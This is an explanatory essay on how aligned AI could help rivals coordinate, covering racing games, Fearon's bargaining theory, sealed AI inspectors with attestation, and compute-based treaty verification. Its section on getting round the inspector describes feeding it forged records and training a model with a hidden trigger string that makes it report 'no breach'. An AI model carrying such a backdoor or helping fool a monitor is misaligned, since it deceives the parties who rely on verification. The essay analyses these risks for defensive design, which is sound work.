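# Aligned AI as a tool for solving the coordination problems that advanced AI creates

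## Why rivals fail to agree on AI, and what aligned AI might change

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their operators want. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines it more narrowly, calling an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what that operator wants. Under this definition, which covers motives but not competence, an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its employer likes them is still aligned. Inspecting a rival's data centre or drafting a treaty also takes competence, so "aligned AI" here means a system that reliably does what its operator intends.

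Neither definition requires the system to be fair to anyone else. An AI aligned with a defence ministry works for the ministry, including when the ministry wants to bluff a rival or hide a training run. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes successful alignment in game-theoretic terms, as a case where the human and the machine have purely common interests. Two aligned systems that face each other therefore have the same conflicts as their owners. Alignment research deals with the "vertical" relation between a machine and an operator with authority over it, whereas international politics and business competition are mostly "horizontal", with several parties and nobody in charge.

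Coordination problems arise in horizontal relations, when parties acting separately reach a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. Advanced AI seems likely to create some serious coordination problems. Some researchers think aligned AI could also help solve them by checking compliance with agreements, finding acceptable terms, making promises binding, improving forecasts and strengthening defences.

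### Risks that remain after alignment

Racing is the most discussed coordination problem that advanced AI creates. Each company or state fears that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead competing AI developers, soon voiced support. Since all four say they would like a slower race, a coordination problem is a reasonable first guess at why their firms are still racing.

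A race can be harmful even after developers have learned to align their current models, because a method that aligns this year's model may fail on next year's, and a developer in a hurry has less time to find out. Haste also weakens protection against theft and, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) stresses, leaves society less time to adapt.

War is a second danger, because a state that expects a rival's AI to leave it helpless has a reason to attack while it still can. Misuse is a third, since a model that reliably serves its operator will serve one who wants to break into a hospital's computers or build a biological weapon, unless its developer has built in refusals that the operator cannot remove.

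Another problem is concentrated power, which *Alignment is not all you need* calls the "power distribution problem". In this case, the AI's obedience is itself the problem. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how the arrival of advanced AI could go badly, describes a government that sends AI systems after its political opponents. These systems "would not leak, whistleblow, or resign", as human officials sometimes do.

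One response is to build AI that refuses to take part in a power grab. The same essay gives two reasons to doubt that this would work. A model inside a classified facility sees too little of the outside world to tell whether a task is part of a plot, and military users will push for versions that refuse less. The author would rather give courts, legislatures, the press and ordinary citizens powerful AI of their own. If that is right, planning should assume that AI will take its owner's side.

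### Why parties miss deals they would both prefer

The most useful account of why rivals fail to agree comes from a paper about war, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would end in. Fearon wanted to explain why they fight instead.

His example is a dispute over $100. Either state can start a war, which would cost each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In whole dollars, those splits run from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. They make up the bargaining range, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. In general, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war costs A and its rival *a* and *b* (as fractions of the prize),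 A's share can lie anywhere between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, a range that exists because war is costly.

Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach a peaceful deal. One is that each side has private information and a reason to misstate it. If both states feel sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. A state that benefits from looking strong will claim to be strong whether it is or not, so the two sides can't correct each other's estimates just by talking. In 1904 Russian leaders thought a victory over Japan almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it announced this, and Japan might have lost the war if it had explained how it planned to win.

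AI makes this worse because rivals' capabilities are hard to observe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, notes that satellites can help to estimate a data centre's capacity but reveal little about the algorithms running inside. Capabilities are even harder to judge from outside when developers keep their best models for internal use. In Fudenberg and Koh's mathematical model of two competing firms, if new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed period, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and restraint becomes harder to sustain.

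Fearon's other reason needs no secrets at all. Sometimes both sides know exactly which deal they want, and one of them will have reason to break it later. Suppose state A is growing stronger. It would gladly promise to keep its future demands modest in exchange for peace today, but once it is strong nothing holds it to the promise. In Fearon's model the declining state B prefers to attack now whenever

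*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning a war now and later, *c* is B's cost of war, and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states give to each period relative to the one before. For states that care about the future almost as much as the present, *δ* is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero, so even a modest expected shift in power can be enough. B need not fear an attack. It fears the peace it will have to accept.

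The essay on AI and war treats this as the more serious mechanism. It gives a probability above 50% that a country which alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that the rest of the world could no longer constrain it. No treaty signed beforehand would bind such a country, so others would have grounds to strike first, even if they would accept a superintelligent neighbour that kept its word. The probability is one writer's judgement, but the argument would hold at a much lower figure because Fearon's condition requires only a large enough shift in power. His model also contains a way out that the AI debate could make more use of. The rising state may gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, since that removes the reason to attack it.

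A related problem arises when striking first improves the odds. Change the $100 example so that the attacker wins three times in four. Each side now expects $55 from a surprise attack, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Deals that both prefer to war still exist, but none that both would keep. (Fearon considered another explanation for war, that some prizes cannot be divided, and thought side payments could usually get around it.)

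### A race between two developers

The same logic fits companies. Two developers each choose between taking care and racing. The table gives the payoffs, with A's first.

| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B takes care, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by taking care. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by taking care. Racing is better for A either way, so it is A's dominant strategy. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by taking care.

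Suppose the developers agree to take care and monitor each other. If one cheats by racing, the other detects it with probability *d* and then races too. The cheat gets 1 if detected and 4 otherwise, for an average of 4 − 3*d*, while keeping the agreement yields 3. So if one developer takes care, the other does at least as well by taking care too when 4 − 3*d* ≤ 3, or *d* ≥ 1/3.

A one-in-three chance of detection is a surprisingly low requirement, and it does not depend on one particular set of payoffs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two AI powers with payoffs of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a successful secret advance and 1.0 for an open race. Its detection threshold is about 32%. Gan chose those payoffs for illustration, so the agreement between the two figures shows only that deterring a moderate temptation to cheat requires a moderate chance of detection.

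All of this assumes that A detects B's secret programme early enough to respond. If A discovers it after B has already won, B keeps its payoff of 4, so only detection in time to respond counts towards *d*. In Gan's example, A has 12 months to respond. A monitoring system that takes 31 months on average to find a cheat is just good enough, because it has a 32% chance of finding one within those 12 months. If A had only 6 months, the system would have to find cheats twice as fast.

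Deterrence at the threshold is also a thin kind of safety. With *d* at 1/3, a developer that cheats anyway gets away with it two times in three. And racing remains a stable outcome: against a rival who races, care pays only *d* on average (1 if the careful side catches up in time, 0 if it doesn't), which is less than the 1 from racing. What a developer expects of its rival therefore matters a great deal. At *d* = 1/3 care makes sense only for a developer certain that the other will keep the deal. At *d* = 1/2 it is enough to think this as likely as not, and at *d* = 2/3 a one-in-four chance will do. Better checking buys tolerance for mistrust. It turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game where each side wants to cooperate if the other does, and Fearon thought that a small number of states should be able to solve that one by talking. (He keeps the name "coordination problem" for this milder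 game.)

Real developers may not face these payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is so dangerous, and so likely to provoke the other side into racing, that it is not even in the racer's own interest. If that is right, the 4 in the table is too high, and the developers need a better estimate of it.

Disagreement about the size of the danger can block a deal as surely as mistrust can. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe play earns more than safe play in every round, even when both players choose it. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players expect 68 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk of losing everything that consistently unsafe play builds up to. Safe play is better for both only if *p* exceeds about 13%. Two developers who believe the risk is 5% would both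 rather race, so they would see no coordination problem to solve. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern. Racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study when disaster risk is low, restraint is the only one when it is high, and both are possible in between.

Larger groups add the problem of free riding. Imagine twenty states, each of which can spend 3 on watching for new diseases to give a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. If all do so, each ends up with 20 − 3 = 17. A state that stops saves 3 and loses 1, so it gains 2 whatever the others do. But if all stop, they all get nothing. The remedy from the two-player race works badly here because the other nineteen can punish a shirker only by hurting each other as well, and a single small shirker is easy to overlook. Gan is somewhat reassured that cooperation is easier when the players are few and the shared stake is large,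 as they would be in a pause between two leading AI powers. Preventing misuse meets these conditions less clearly, because capable models spread to many actors.

### The optimistic case

The idea that AI might help with such problems became a research programme in 2020. Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They complained that the field's famous successes came in chess, Go and poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss and the players have no reason to cooperate. They proposed working instead on four capabilities: understanding other parties, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions.

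The paper drew directly on Fearon. Understanding and communication address failures of information, while commitment addresses cases where information is not the obstacle. The paper used the prisoner's dilemma to show why commitment has to be conditional. If B promises unconditionally to take care, A still does better by racing. If B can bind itself to take care if and only if A does, A gets a payoff of 3 by taking care and 1 by racing, so A no longer has a reason to race. In 2020 this was mostly an agenda for machines that did not yet exist. The paper also acknowledged that cooperative skill can be used to exclude outsiders, and that some of the same abilities are useful for coercion.

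Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, lists three groups of AI tools to build. Epistemic tools help people see what is coming, through forecasting systems, automated fact-checking, and assistance with hard philosophical questions. Coordination tools help parties respond together, through automated negotiation, treaty verification, and monitoring that reveals only what is necessary. Risk-targeted tools address particular dangers, for example by automating safety research, protecting AI models from theft, or screening for dangerous pathogens.

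Part of their argument for working on these tools is that speeding up a helpful tool usually does not require consensus, while delaying a dangerous capability often does, because anyone who refuses to wait can spoil the delay. A single group can assemble training data, write a benchmark, improve an interface or persuade an AI company to set aside computing power. Since AI moves fast, they argue, even a gain of a few months might put a protective capability ahead of the danger it addresses, though whether the tools can arrive in time is a hard question. They thought that around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on this work. A follow-up, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), added detail, including neutral systems that find bargains using confidential information from each side, and verification by trusted intermediaries. It describes these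 as early sketches. Both documents make a case for building the tools but offer little evidence that they work.

The argument about acting alone holds for building a tool but not for using it. One company can write the software for an AI inspector, a system that examines one party's secret data and reports only an agreed answer to the other, but nobody can make a rival government let it in. Sorting the tools by the failure each is meant to fix makes this difference clear.

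| What blocks the deal | Tool meant to fix it | Who has to accept the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Each side misstates its capabilities or hides cheating | AI inspector | The inspected party and the party relying on the answer |
| Each side conceals what it would settle for | AI mediator, which hears all sides and proposes terms | Everyone negotiating |
| Promises that will later be worth breaking | AI delegate, an agent acting for one party, with instructions that party cannot quietly change | The party relying on the promise |
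| Different beliefs about the danger | Shared AI forecasts | Everyone whose beliefs need to move |
| Attack pays, for a state or a terrorist | AI-built defences | Mostly the defender alone |
| Free riding in a large group | Cheaper monitoring, and negotiation over many issues at once | Most of the group |

Defences fit the unilateral argument best. Most of the other tools require a rival to trust a machine. Alignment, as defined above, lets an owner trust its own system but does not give a rival grounds to trust it. A government deciding whether to admit an AI inspector needs evidence, of a kind a hostile builder could not fake, that the inspector serves the agreed task and follows nobody's private instructions.

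The table has no row for concentrated power. A small group that uses obedient AI to take over a country gets what it wanted, so it has not missed a deal it would have preferred. Better coordination might even help such a group. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that some of their tools could let small cliques gain and keep power at everyone else's expense, and that commitment tools could set off a race to extort others with credible threats.

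## How an AI inspector could check secret information without revealing it

States seldom let rivals inspect wherever they like, even though this could show that they are keeping an arms agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse for a reason unrelated to cheating: inspectors with enough access to catch a breach would also learn things that help an enemy, such as where a state's defences are weak. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

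In their mathematical model, monitoring must be intrusive enough to deter cheating, but discreet enough that the inspecting side would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack or arm. Suppose that deterring a breach takes a 40% chance of catching it, but any inspection with more than a 30% chance of doing so reveals too much. No level of monitoring then meets both conditions, and the two sides go on arming although both would prefer a deal.

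Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived there. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman think the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between proving compliance and protecting security. That is hard to establish about any war, but the case shows that turning inspectors away is weak evidence of cheating.

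In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union partly worked around this problem. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms, so the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed only narrower inspections. American officials also devised a factory sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted ones. An AI inspector would apply the same principle to documents, computer code and logs.

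In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring exposes nothing of military value, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. The model assumes that more access can always make detection likely enough to deter cheating, and that inspectors seldom accuse the innocent. Coe and Vaynman considered using a third-party inspector who could go everywhere and would report only whether the state was complying. But a state may doubt that the third party is impartial, or fear that its rival will infiltrate the inspection team, as happened in Iraq. An AI inspector is an interesting candidate because, unlike with a human inspector, its owners can erase its memory and its critics can take it apart.

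If the inspector can answer only "yes" or "no", each answer reveals at most one bit of information, enough to halve a list of possibilities. Twenty answers could single out one possibility in a million, so the parties have to limit the number of questions as well as their wording. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and warns that even a series of innocuous reports could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. Rivals could combine the reports with satellite images and records of power use, and store them for better AI to analyse later.

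### A sealed model with two possible answers

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, worked out how a machine could take the third party's place. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores its customers' data safely, and the business wants to keep its code and databases to itself. An inspection along their lines would go like this:

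1. The regulator and the business agree on a model.
2. They agree on its exact instructions, for example to answer YES only if the way the business stores private data puts customers at risk.
3. They limit the input to the relevant code and databases, which the model can read but not change.
4. They limit the output to YES or NO, and a separate program blocks anything else.
5. The model examines the data in a sealed environment and gives its answer.
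6. The operator wipes the environment.

The wiping makes the model "stateless", meaning it retains nothing between jobs. It therefore cannot carry a secret into its next job or treat a party differently because of an earlier job. The limits on input and output are part of what Shumailov and colleagues call information flow control, which means fixing in advance every path by which data may enter or leave. They also imagine an extreme version in which the model is built into a chip. The parties would X-ray the chip, compare it with the blueprints, run it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power afterwards.

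A more practical version would use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Both sides still need to know that the agreed model is the one running inside, which is the purpose of attestation. One party sends the processor a fresh random number. The processor computes a hash of its program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key protected by the hardware:

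*signature* = Sign(*secret key*; Hash(*program*), *random number*)

The party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. The random number is new each time, so nobody can reuse a signature from an earlier honest run. Attestation identifies the program, but it doesn't show whether the program has good judgement or whether the host has supplied the real data.

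### Why cryptography alone is not enough

Cryptographers already know how to compute on secrets, with stronger guarantees than any AI model can offer. One method is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Shumailov and colleagues describe two companies that want to know how many customer age ranges they both target. Each company writes a 1 for every range it targets and a 0 for every range it doesn't, say 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. A simple circuit counts the positions where both lists have a 1, and in this example there is one. The first company scrambles the circuit by replacing every possible 0 and 1 with a random key. The second company collects the keys for its own list, through a procedure that hides which ones it took, and runs the scrambled circuit. The result is a scrambled total, which the first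 company helps it read.

This works well when someone can write the question as a small circuit. A question like "does this research look like weapons work?" requires turning a whole language model into a circuit, which is very slow to run. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes to produce each token (a word or piece of a word) from a fairly small model. At that speed, an inspector that reasoned for 1,000 tokens before answering would take about three and a half days.

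The other main method is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In a textbook example, a prover claims to have coloured the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, covers every point, and lets a sceptic uncover any two linked points. They repeat this for many rounds, with a new shuffle each time. If the colouring is valid, the sceptic only sees two different colours in random order, and so learns nothing about the colouring as a whole. If it is invalid, at least one link joins two points of the same colour. In a network with 100 links, a sceptic who picks links at random has at least a 1% chance of exposing the fraud in each round, so the chance of it surviving 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

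Proofs like this require no trust in anyone's judgement, but many inspections call for judgement. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved that no zero-knowledge method can handle every claim that rests on an outside opinion or measurement, even if the checker can work much longer than the original computation took. Their example is a company that wants to show that a secret molecule passes a laboratory test. Anyone who repeats the test needs a sample, which reveals the molecule.

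Chiesa and colleagues also found a way to use laboratory results. If the laboratory signs its result, the company can prove in zero knowledge that it holds a signed pass. But the laboratory sees the molecule, and everyone has to trust it to sign only genuine results. When the opinion comes from an AI model, they suggest that trusted hardware could run the model and sign its answers. So for questions of judgement, even the cryptographic method depends on a sealed and attested model.

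Language models have the opposite weakness, since they can take on vague questions but may get exact ones wrong. In January 2025 Shumailov and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 1,000 random networks of 5 to 25 points and asked it to check proposed three-colourings. Its accuracy was 35%, worse than tossing a coin. When it accepted a colouring it was right 83% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the valid ones, so as an inspector it would have accused most honest parties. That score is now out of date, but a more lasting finding from the same test is that the models more often wrote a correct program for checking a colouring than checked one correctly themselves. Where the parties can state a rule exactly, an AI system can write a program to do the checking instead of doing it directly.

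### A working system and its results

Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working system of this kind in September 2026. They ran three open-weight models, which anyone can download, inside a trusted execution environment with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip. The models were asked to answer questions about a private document, find what several private collections have in common, and answer questions from a private database. In each task, they were supposed to leave out certain details, such as names, places and dates.

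A sealed model can still repeat a secret in its answer, so Duddu and He retrained each model with latent adversarial training, which teaches it to withhold protected details even when an attacker disturbs its internal activity. They added a second model that screens every answer and rewrites any that contains a secret. They also padded every answer to a fixed length so that an observer could not estimate how much the model had written by timing its response. Signed fingerprints tie each answer to the model, instructions and input that produced it.

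The table gives the results for questions about a private document. The leak figures show how often answers disclosed a protected detail, verbatim or in paraphrase, when an attacker designed the questions to extract it. The last column shows how closely the models' answers to ordinary questions matched the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Leaks without protection | Leaks after retraining | Leaks after retraining and screening | Answer score, before and after |
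|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 20% | 3% | 0.64, 0.62 |
| gemma-2-9b | 100% | 12% | 1% | 0.81, 0.80 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% | 21% | 2% | 0.73, 0.71 |

With full protection, average leakage was at most 5% on all three tasks. Answers mostly stayed about as good as before, though gemma's score for finding what collections have in common fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Screening an answer took about 9 seconds, and rewriting it took another 29. Fingerprinting the model took about a minute at the start, and attestation then added less than 0.2% to the running time. Large archives are a bigger obstacle because, to hide which records matter, the model reads the entire database in the same order for every batch of questions. Duddu and He consider this prohibitive beyond about 100,000 records.

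Duddu and He describe their leakage figures as a lower bound because an automatic tool marked the protected details, and anything it missed counted as harmless. They also used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to screen the answers and to judge whether the screened answers leaked, so the judge may miss the same leaks as the screen. And a weapons laboratory's most sensitive secret might be a pattern across many documents, which no list of names and dates would cover.

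A one-word answer would leak far less than the free text in these experiments, but it would be no more accurate. The threat model also assumes that chip manufacturers are trustworthy and excludes side channels, which are physical traces, such as timing or power use, that reveal what a processor is doing. Hospitals that want to compare records might reasonably accept both omissions, but two hostile governments would probably consider untrustworthy manufacturers and side channels most of the problem.

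Sometimes more than one word has to leave the sealed environment, for instance when an alarm needs supporting evidence. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026, *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*) built a system that records the exact content, recipient and stated reason of every disclosure before it is made. The data's owner can read this log, and nobody can alter it without detection. In a test with AI agents that often contacted outside services, the log added only 0.44% to the time each task took. The log does not stop leaks, so Shiina and colleagues assume an operator who behaves well when users could notice misconduct. That is plausible for a company with a reputation to protect, but a government that has just obtained a rival's secret may not care that the rival knows.

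A commercial system similar to the AI inspector is already in testing. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which searches business customers' conversations for signs of misuse. OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic had instead introduced a 30-day retention period for the data of businesses using two of its most capable models. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team working on such systems, lists appeals and software updates among the challenges. Updates would also complicate the use of a treaty inspector, because each one changes the program's fingerprint and both sides would have to approve the inspector again.

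### What one answer is worth

Suppose an inspector catches 90% of breaches and wrongly accuses 5% of honest parties, and the other side initially puts the chance of a breach at 10%. In 1,000 such cases, 100 parties are cheating and 900 are honest. The inspector accuses 90 of the cheats and 45 of the honest parties, so the probability of a breach after an accusation is 90/135, or about 67%. The inspector clears the other 10 cheats and 855 honest parties, so the probability after a clear result is 10/865, or about 1.2%.

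How much the other side should believe there has been a breach after an inspection depends heavily on its prior suspicion. If it initially put the chance of a breach at 1%, an alarm would raise that to only about 15%. If it started at 50%, an alarm would raise that to 95%, and a clear result would still leave it at nearly 10%. The same clear result can therefore reassure a friendly government but not a hostile one.

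A one-in-three chance of detection was enough to deter cheating in the two-developer race, so 90% seems more than sufficient. False alarms are a bigger problem. An honest party inspected every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, if errors occur independently. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a party that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. It therefore makes more sense for an alarm to trigger a second inspection than a penalty. If a second inspector with the same error rates also raises the alarm, the probability of a breach rises from 67% to 97%. This holds only if the two inspectors' errors are independent, so running the same model on the same files again would add almost no evidence.

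How much remaining doubt a government should accept is a political judgement that no calculation can settle. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

### Getting round the inspector

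The simplest way to defeat an AI inspector is to give it false or incomplete records. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because a forged log's fingerprint is as valid as any other. If half of all cheats can keep the evidence from the inspector, detection drops from 90% to 45%, and a clear result lowers suspicion only from 10% to 6%. Detection would still be above the one-in-three threshold for deterrence, so inspections might continue to deter cheating even if a clear result no longer reassured anyone.

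Sealing the inspector makes this problem worse, because it then has access only to what its host supplies. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes an AI auditor that can ask for missing material. Its report would include its answer, how good its access was, and whether anyone had tried to distort its conclusions. Forethought also suggests building prototypes that try to tell a real computing environment from a counterfeit one. If a meter signs each reading when it is taken, the host cannot rewrite the reading later, though the host can still run machines that have no meter. Forethought regards confidential monitoring as one of its more difficult proposals, because the most useful versions need very high reliability. It suggests legal and financial audits as early applications.

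Hidden bias in the model is harder to detect. A developer could train a model to output "no breach" whenever a particular string of characters appears in the data, and attestation would still confirm that the agreed model had done the inspection. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to find the trigger, because even a string of eight random letters has more than 200 billion possible forms.

The main reply is joint vetting. Each side can try the inspector on test cases that the other has never seen, some with planted breaches. If it catches the breach in each of 300 randomly chosen cases, the testers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar cases. That result does not apply to records designed to fool the inspector. Vetting also requires both sides to have a copy of the model, so the side facing inspection can practise on its copy until a forgery passes. Shumailov and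 colleagues raise this objection to using open models.

If each side supplies one inspector and either inspector can trigger a closer look, a model secretly biased toward its maker cannot clear that maker alone. Each side would therefore have less to gain from building in bias. The false alarm rate would rise, though, from 5% to nearly 10% if the two models make independent errors.

Daley would give the most sensitive assessments to a panel that both sides trust. The panel would work from agreed assumptions about what a cheat could do, and its results would be independently replicated. Joint testing could start before any treaty exists. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the nuclear test-ban treaty. Daley warns that AI would require much shorter cycles of development and testing.

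Both sides would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, because attestation signatures depend on its keys. Duddu and He's system and the one Shiina and colleagues tested both rely on American companies, so a Chinese government would have to believe that no American agency could forge a signature or read the sealed memory. Physical access is another risk because whoever hosts the machine is in the best position to measure its power use or tamper with it. Shumailov and colleagues also warned that the H100, the chip in Duddu and He's system, has no built-in way to keep its working memory confidential.

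Their metal-cage thought experiment suggests a way to rely less on the manufacturer. The inspecting side could supply the machine, and the inspected side could supply a shielded room that lets nothing out except the one-word answer. The inspected side would then destroy the machine, so that any secrets in a hidden memory never left the building. The inspected side could also repeat the inspection on its own computer, with its own copy of the model, and object if the answers differed. To discourage the supplier from tampering, it might ask for ten machines, choose one at random and take the other nine apart. The inspecting side would still need seals, or people at the door, to stop the inspected side from interfering with the machine during the run. This would be slow and expensive, but two governments might find it easier to accept than a promise from a chip company.

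Deleting the inspector's data protects secrets, but if the parties later dispute an alarm, the inspector no longer has the data that triggered it. Signed fingerprints of the input partly solve this problem. The inspected party keeps its own records and can still refuse to produce them, but if it does produce them, anyone with the fingerprint can confirm that they are the same records the inspector checked.

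### Answers that anyone can check

People can trust a computer-checked proof without trusting whoever wrote it, because this kind of mathematical proof is written in a formal language, in steps small enough for a simple program to verify. AI systems now write such proofs for difficult open problems, and a mathematician who distrusts the AI can run the checker independently. Rivals could demand similar proofs about parts of an inspector, for example that its output filter can pass only two words or that its wiping routine overwrites every file. Each side could verify the proof with its own checker. The proof would apply to the software as the parties had described it, but would not show that the chip works as its manufacturer claims.

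An old suspicion about cryptography shows why checkable answers are useful. In 2000 the US government published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help to secure much of the web. Valsorda, a cryptographer who announced a bounty for the curves' origin, explains that a hash function turned a starting number, or seed, into some of each curve's parameters. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining them. The hash function prevented the agency from choosing a curve directly, but if the agency knew of a secret weakness, it could have tried different seeds until one produced a weak curve. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) reports that the employee who generated the seeds later tried to reconstruct them but had forgotten the phrase he used.

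Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) that one of its internal models had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. Valsorda reproduced the result (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, October 2026), so the finding does not rest on Anthropic's word alone.

The seeds were public, but most of what an AI inspector examines would be secret. If the inspector raises an alarm, it can identify a particular record, and the parties can agree to open only that record to check. An all-clear is a claim about all the data, so no single record can confirm it. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI models that hold secrets. One prompt that extracts a secret is enough to show that a model leaks, whereas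 certifying that it is safe requires a limit on leakage for every prompt in a defined range. Honest parties therefore face the harder task, because the all-clear they want others to believe depends more on complete data and a trustworthy inspector than an alarm does.

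## What AI can and cannot check in an agreement about AI

An AI inspector can check only the data it receives, so an agreement about AI works best if it limits something that is hard to hide. Most detailed proposals limit computing power. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks, and the chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, calls monitoring this computing the most straightforward verifiable limit on AI.

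Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in a single training run. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on models trained with more than that (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found outright limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The strictest comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous AI development.

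An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, or about 10²¹ in a month. A run of 10²⁵ operations therefore needs about 10,000 H100s for a month. The table gives the same calculation for other caps, along with Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of how visible a site of each size would be.

| Operations in the run | H100s needed for a month | Power | What an observer could notice |
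|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 100 MW | A site that is difficult to conceal |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment on a small building |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 10²³ | 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with no obvious cooling |

A patient cheat can also move down a row by taking longer, since 1,000 chips reach 10²⁵ operations in ten months.

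### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register each chip there and follow it to its data centre. For chips already in use, each country would declare its sites. Inspectors would then check a random sample of the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart thought most of this could be ready within a year, and cite the continuous monitoring of sites under the START nuclear treaties as a precedent.

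Chips could also report their location. Servers around the world would send a chip a message and time its reply to work out the farthest it could be from each server. But anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can send the replies from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a working version would take two to four years.

Chips sold before the agreement are the main difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A party with a million H100s could reach even the highest proposed cap, 10²⁷, in about a month.

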